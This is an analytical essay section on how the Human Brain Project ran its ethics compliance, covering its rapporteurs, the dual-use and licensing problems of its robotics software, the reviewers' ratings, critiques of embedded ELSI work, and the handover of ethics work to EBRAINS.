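In April 2023 Guerrero combined the findings of seventeen named rapporteurs, with at least one for each of the nine work packages, into a single document. Not all of them were laboratory scientists. Tonii Leach, the only rapporteur listed for the work package on brain-inspired computing, worked at De Montfort University's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where several of the ethics staff were also based. An ethicist in that role probably needs less training, but knows less about the science and is less of a colleague to the people doing it.

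The entries are uneven. The work package for communication and innovation covers website cookies and the mailing list for an internal newsletter. Researchers in brain-inspired computing thought many of their tasks were too basic to raise clear ethical problems, because they expected no practical applications before the grant ended. Their entry includes the sensible question of how a discussion of ethics can start early enough to be useful but not so early that nobody can foresee anything.

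Other entries mostly offer reassurance, for example that all partners comply with data protection law or that the risk of misuse is "minimal". These statements may well be true, but rapporteurs had some reason to present colleagues' work in a good light, because the document was public and its intended readers included the Commission's reviewers and the project's leaders. The frankest entry, from the ethics researchers' own work package, reports continuing difficulties with hierarchies between disciplines and a tendency to add ethical and social issues to the science as an afterthought.

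### The robot software and military use

The Neurorobotics Platform lets researchers connect a simulated brain to a simulated robot and see how the robot behaves. Armies could also be interested in the software. Francesca Cavallaro of the Technical University of Munich was the rapporteur for this work package. According to its entry in Guerrero's overview, it is difficult to keep armies from using the software because of the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use a program for any purpose.

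The team expressed its wishes in a disclaimer on its website, but the disclaimer does not take away the rights that the licence has already given users. To exclude armies, the team would have had to release the software under a different licence, and most programmers would then no longer have called it open source.

The same work package handled a security problem much more easily because the developers could make the necessary change themselves. Online access to the platform carried a risk, so the team began to encrypt the data that passed between users' browsers and its service. Military use was harder because it created a conflict between open science and preventing harm, both of which the project had committed to under responsible research and innovation. The entry contains two suggestions for dealing with this conflict, a risk-benefit analysis and a policy, but Guerrero doesn't report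 whether anyone carried out either.

The HBP has more control over the use of its brain-inspired computers when it offers them through an online service than when the hardware itself is sold or lent. Researchers must sign an agreement that rules out harmful dual use before they can use the online service, and the project could refuse access to anyone who would not sign. The developers of SpiNNaker, one of the machines, had so far sold or lent its circuit boards only under a strict academic licence, but the British research grant that paid for the design did not require them to continue doing so.

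A rapporteur could therefore record a problem, explain it to the EAB and press colleagues for whatever remedy was within their control. In the robotics case, the remedy was a paragraph on a website, and the overview does not say whether the rapporteur or the developers thought of it. Only the governing bodies could have decided between openness and control. The rapporteurs could reach those bodies through the Dual Use Working Group, but they had no vote on the decision.

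### Staff turnover

The programme depended on individuals, and scientists on short contracts move often. Rainey and colleagues report good uptake after a workshop for rapporteurs at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, which focused on dual use. The rapporteurs expressed considerable interest in ethical issues beyond compliance. But people were already changing roles within their institutions, and the ethics staff expected that maintaining the links would take further work. When a rapporteur left, the ethics staff lost a contact who knew both the research and the procedures, and the EAB lost one of its few direct sources of information.

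By 2023 at least five of the nine work packages had two or more rapporteurs, so one departure would not leave any of those five without a contact. The robotics platform still had only one named rapporteur. The yearly one-pager probably also made handovers easier, since a successor could start from a written list.

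## How researchers, Commission reviewers and outside scholars judged the system

Everyone who judged the compliance system saw only part of it. The Commission's ethics reviewers could look tasks up in the registry, but they examined the project only at intervals. The HBP's scientists knew the system from using it, but mostly within one work package. Outside scholars had the least to lose by criticising it, but they knew it mainly through publications and conferences.

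### The Commission's ratings

Knight reports the Commission's grades in his essay in Bitsch's collection. He calls the early ethics reviews unsatisfactory, and the staff revised the process in every phase. The project first received the highest rating, "excellent", in May 2022, more than eight and a half years after it began and with only one Commission review left.

Knight had led the work that the reviewers were grading, and he doesn't give their reasons or say how "excellent" differs from the grade below. But he openly reports the project's early failures, and the Commission helped to pay for the book he was writing in, so he is unlikely to have misreported the grade. It probably reflects what such reviewers mainly check, which is whether a project has the permissions it needs and can prove it. The work had also changed by 2022, when the project did much less animal research than at the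 start.

According to Stahl, the reviewers kept asking which ethical issues the project raised, and their comments encouraged the staff to draw the ethics map. The reviewers of 2022 were therefore grading a system that the staff had built partly to answer earlier reviewers' questions. A good mark from them is stronger evidence about the paperwork than about whether scientists had begun to think differently about their research.

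### The final assessment

In September 2024, a year after the project ended, the Commission published Pipa and colleagues' assessment of the project's ten years. The five experts had taken part in the project's regular reviews, some of them for the whole decade. Their remit included how the project was run and governed, but they did not judge its ethics management, the advisory board or the rapporteurs.

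Pipa and colleagues mention ethics only in passing. They praise the health-data platforms for complying with the GDPR and credit the project with consulting the public on subjects such as consciousness and the use of AI in neuroscience. They are less impressed by how much hospitals and researchers used the results. Sharing clinical data securely across borders proved difficult, progress was slow, and use of the Medical Informatics Platform "has remained limited". The ethics staff had cited that platform's privacy-conscious design as one of their successes.

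The choice of panel members and interviewees may explain why the assessment has so little on the subject. The panel's members worked in neuroinformatics, psychology, neuroscience and bioengineering. The three interviewees it names, Katrin Amunts, Jan Bjaalie and Steve Furber, were all scientists rather than ethics staff. The lack of a verdict therefore doesn't indicate approval or criticism.

### What the scientists thought

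Most of the evidence about scientists' attitudes comes from people whose job was to interest those scientists in ethics. The Foresight Lab's researchers reported of the first 30 months that many scientists at their workshops were already worried about the consequences of their work. The ethics staff likewise described rapporteurs who were interested in ethics. Both groups relied on their own dealings with colleagues rather than on a survey of the consortium, and scientists who disliked the subject could stay away from the workshops.

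The feedback from the project's ethics training comes closer to a survey. George Ogoh, who worked on the training, writes in Bitsch's collection that the team developed 17 modules on subjects such as data governance, dual use and research integrity. Attendance exceeded the target of 150 by 70%, reaching about 255. Only about half of the participants tended to fill in the feedback form, and over 90% of the responses were positive, so a little under half of those who attended are known to have been satisfied. Some of them may not have belonged to the project, since the team had opened the training to outsiders. Their satisfaction also doesn't show that the training led anyone to change an experiment.

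Guerrero was less positive in an April 2023 overview, reporting that some scientists didn't know what support existed and some thought their work was too basic to raise ethical problems. The Foresight Lab had heard the latter view years earlier, when scientists said their research might well affect society one day, but that nobody could predict how and regulators would have to deal with the results.

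This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. A technology is easy to change early in its development, but nobody yet knows enough to say which changes are needed. By the time its harm is visible, it is part of everyday life and hard to change. The Foresight Lab's researchers thought scientists could use the dilemma to avoid being held to account.

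The scientists had a point, because someone who studies how networks of artificial neurons learn can't list the products that may follow. But applications were sometimes closer than they assumed. Pipa and colleagues report that work on the SpiNNaker computer led to a company that was running pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

### Lessons from the first 30 months

The Foresight Lab belonged to the same subproject as the ethics staff but had no part in checking approvals. Its researchers knew the system well and admitted that their view of it was partial.

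One of their lessons was that the ethicists arrived after scientists had already made many of the important choices. Advocates of responsible research and innovation want ethicists to be involved before scientists settle the direction of their work. Formally, the HBP did this, because it had planned its ethics programme two years before it began, but several of its main parts were much older than the grant. The brain simulation work and SpiNNaker both went back to 2005, as did a forerunner of BrainScaleS, the project's other brain-inspired computer.

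Another lesson was that formal checks can get in the way of trust. A doctoral student associated with the Lab was studying one of the simulation laboratories from the inside, and the scientists there came to trust her and her colleagues. They invited the student and a member of the Lab to a closed workshop in London. That led to a larger meeting in Switzerland between the project's modellers and outside researchers, many of whom had been suspicious of the HBP. The Lab's researchers doubted that formal channels could have achieved this. They wanted to keep such contacts separate from ethics management, which they regarded as essentially an audit.

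Knight, by contrast, wants compliance officers to start wider conversations about ethics. Both positions rest on personal experience, and they may suit different people. A scientist who needs help with a consent form may welcome such a conversation, but one who has doubts about a whole line of research may prefer to discuss them with someone who doesn't also inspect the paperwork.

The Lab's researchers also repeatedly had to correct colleagues who believed that the project had handed ethics over to the ethics subproject. They found it hardest to get their recommendations to influence the project's decisions. They warned that the HBP had not planned for a proper archive, and that without one later historians would struggle to establish what had worked.

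### The list that Stahl wanted back

Early in the project, its ethics researchers argued at length over whether to write what they called the "laundry list", a list of the ethical issues they expected with a position on each. The opponents, who won, said that the number of possible future issues might be infinite and that trying to cover them all would leave too little effort for any of them.

Stahl writes in Bitsch's collection that he would now argue more strongly for the list. He reviewed the ethics map seven or eight years after the staff drew it up and found that every category still mattered. Data protection and dual use remained highly relevant, and the main addition was AI. Stahl concludes that ethical issues usually change slowly, so past issues are a good guide to future ones. A new project could start with lists that other scholars have published and continue the discussion in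 case unexpected issues appear.

The comparison is a fairly easy test of the map, because categories as broad as "data protection" would still apply after almost any change in the research. AI is also a large omission. Pipa and colleagues say the original HBP proposal didn't mention AI, so a list based on the proposal might have omitted it too. But one of the Foresight Lab's early reports had covered AI, including its military uses and its effects on jobs. Some of the knowledge was therefore available in Stahl's own subproject, and a list would have worked only if somebody had kept adding to it.

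Even an incomplete list of ethical issues would have been useful. The Commission's reviewers wanted to know what the issues were, and scientists who thought basic research raised none could have disputed specific examples.

### The 2016 debate

In early 2016 the journal *AJOB Neuroscience* published an article by Christen and colleagues and several responses to it. The contributors included Christen and Bringedal of the advisory board, so some of the criticism came from people with a role in the system.

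Christen and colleagues examined "Big Neuroscience", which tries to unify knowledge that small groups had traditionally produced by working on separate questions. They argued that computing had a decisive role in such projects because it structures and guides the research. For example, a simulation needs particular kinds of data, which can affect what experimenters choose to measure and whom they work with. Their analysis therefore covered the reasons people give for such large projects, and how computing affects relations between researchers and the knowledge they produce. A committee doesn't need to consider these issues to approve a single brain scan, and a registry of approvals doesn't cover them.

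Stahl and colleagues replied for the ethics staff, presenting the ethics map and an approach their subtitle calls "Reflective and Dialogical". The map couldn't show whether a simulation project on this scale was a good idea, and people employed by the project were not in the best position to say it was a bad one.

Another response, *Go Big or Go Home*, centres on independence. In it, Meirom, Shavit and colleagues complained that the original article had left out the organised study of ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The modern form of this study began with the Human Genome Project. James Watson, who led the American part of that project, made an apparently unplanned remark that a share of the budget should go to such work. The share was 3% at first and later 5%, close to what the HBP spent on its ethics and society work.

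Meirom and colleagues set out the case against this arrangement quite fully. Critics say that ethicists who depend on a big project for money become yes-men who give it an appearance of oversight. They aren't free to question its foundations, so they drift towards trivial questions and helping the research along. The reply is mainly practical. Big projects give ethicists money they would struggle to find elsewhere and regular contact with scientists who would otherwise avoid them. Ethicists inside a project can also point out problems before they become expensive to fix. Meirom and colleagues conclude that each side benefits and that ELSI could not have had the same success outside a large consortium.

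They offer little evidence for that success. They mention a suggestion that the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination grew out of ELSI research, but they say almost nothing about the HBP's own procedures. Their argument fits part of the HBP's history, since working inside the project gave its ethicists a say in how it handled data. But the project's founding aims were already fixed when the ethics staff began work, which fits the critics' worry.

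### Three invited outsiders

In February 2023 the project held an online conference on the future of responsible brain research, and several speakers then wrote essays for Bitsch's collection. The project had invited them to write, so they had some reason to soften any criticism.

René von Schomberg, a philosopher at Aachen University who helped to develop the idea of responsible innovation, praises the HBP for openly discussing the ethics of its research but objects that it did not govern the innovation that follows. He cites electroconvulsive therapy, which doctors first used in 1938. American regulators did not classify the equipment as a medical device until 1976, and first discussed requiring pre-sale approval in 2011. Doctors still know little about how the treatment works. Von Schomberg fears that companies will use open brain data to produce many more such devices, with private algorithms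 that neither regulators nor other scientists can examine.

He proposes an independent assessment of what the project's data do and don't establish, and a code of conduct for companies that use the data. He also thinks no project can make innovation responsible by itself, because much depends on regulators and on how governments fund research.

The project's own documents support much of his objection. According to Guerrero, the innovation team collected research groups' plans for bringing their results to market but left the ethical assessment to specialists in responsible research. The team promised to tell the ethics committee about any risks it noticed in work with companies. Research groups did have to consider ethical issues before their technology could reach level 1, the lowest on the project's scale of technical maturity, but at that stage a group knows least about how people will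 use its product.

Companies were also developing devices of the kind that worry von Schomberg. Pipa and colleagues count 12 start-ups based on the project's research, including one that is developing a visual implant for blind people and another that sells spinal cord stimulation. On innovation, they complain mainly that the HBP did not pursue it strategically enough. They wanted more help for businesses, whereas von Schomberg wanted somebody to decide which businesses deserved help.

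His code of conduct would face the same difficulty that the robotics team had with its open-source licence. He suggests making responsible innovation part of the licence terms, which would give the code some force but make the software and data less open.

Judy Illes would probably be wary of the code too. She is a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia and chairs the International Brain Initiative, a network of national and regional brain projects. In the same collection, she warns ethicists not to "overstate, overclaim, overpromise, or over create codes of conduct and regulations". She wants ethical guidance to be practical and based on evidence. She also thinks excited talk about mind reading distracts people from the treatment of brain disease and from the many patients who can't get it. She doesn't assess the HBP's procedures in her essay, but her warning seems to apply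 to the former board members, since they admitted overselling.

Karen Rommelfanger, who founded the Institute of Neuroethics, is the most positive of the three. She calls the HBP "an important exemplar" because it included ethics and philosophy from the beginning, though she is sure there were struggles. She also says that many organisations have no agreed way to measure what such work achieves. Academic papers are easy to count, but she would rather know whether scientists design and carry out their studies differently. The HBP's published results include many papers but very little about whether scientists changed how they work.

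### What EBRAINS kept

Knight reports that EBRAINS successfully adopted the compliance process. EBRAINS also took over many of the arrangements for handling data. Damian Eke's essay in Bitsch's collection lists data protection officers, a data governance working group and committees that review access requests. Guerrero adds that EBRAINS hired a legal adviser and certified data protection officer when it became the project's coordinator in 2021.

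The HBP's ethics staff followed about a hundred tasks, each with a leader they could write to. EBRAINS had 8,475 users by September 2023, according to Pipa and colleagues, and later more than 10,000. Most had never been part of the HBP consortium, which involved some 500 researchers. An infrastructure can check the data it accepts and require users to sign an agreement, but it can't hold yearly meetings with all of them about their work.

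The project set up a task force on the wider ethical questions in early 2021. Amal Matar of Uppsala University describes its work in Bitsch's collection. The task force wrote an Ethics and Society Vision, which the EBRAINS board of directors adopted, and helped outline an Ethics and Society Committee. This committee would advise EBRAINS on fulfilling the vision and take up ethical problems on its own initiative. One option under discussion was to include a data governance expert.

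Funding was the system's weak point. Guerrero wrote in an overview that there were "hardly any resources available" for this kind of work after the final grant, and asked who would pay for it at the national branches of EBRAINS. Ogoh expected the ethics team to be gone once that grant ended. The team had put its training materials online, but he thought future users were unlikely to find them without help, or to study them unless required to. In January 2024 the Commission began a new €38 million grant, which Pipa and colleagues describe as funding to develop the infrastructure's services until 2026.

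The planned committee was also weaker than the body that members of the public had asked for. In 2021 and 2022 the Danish Board of Technology Foundation consulted more than 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries. Their first recommendation, as reported in Bitsch's collection, was an independent European board to "oversee and control the collection, access and sharing of data". The committee Matar describes would guide and advise, which is roughly what the Ethics Advisory Board could do.
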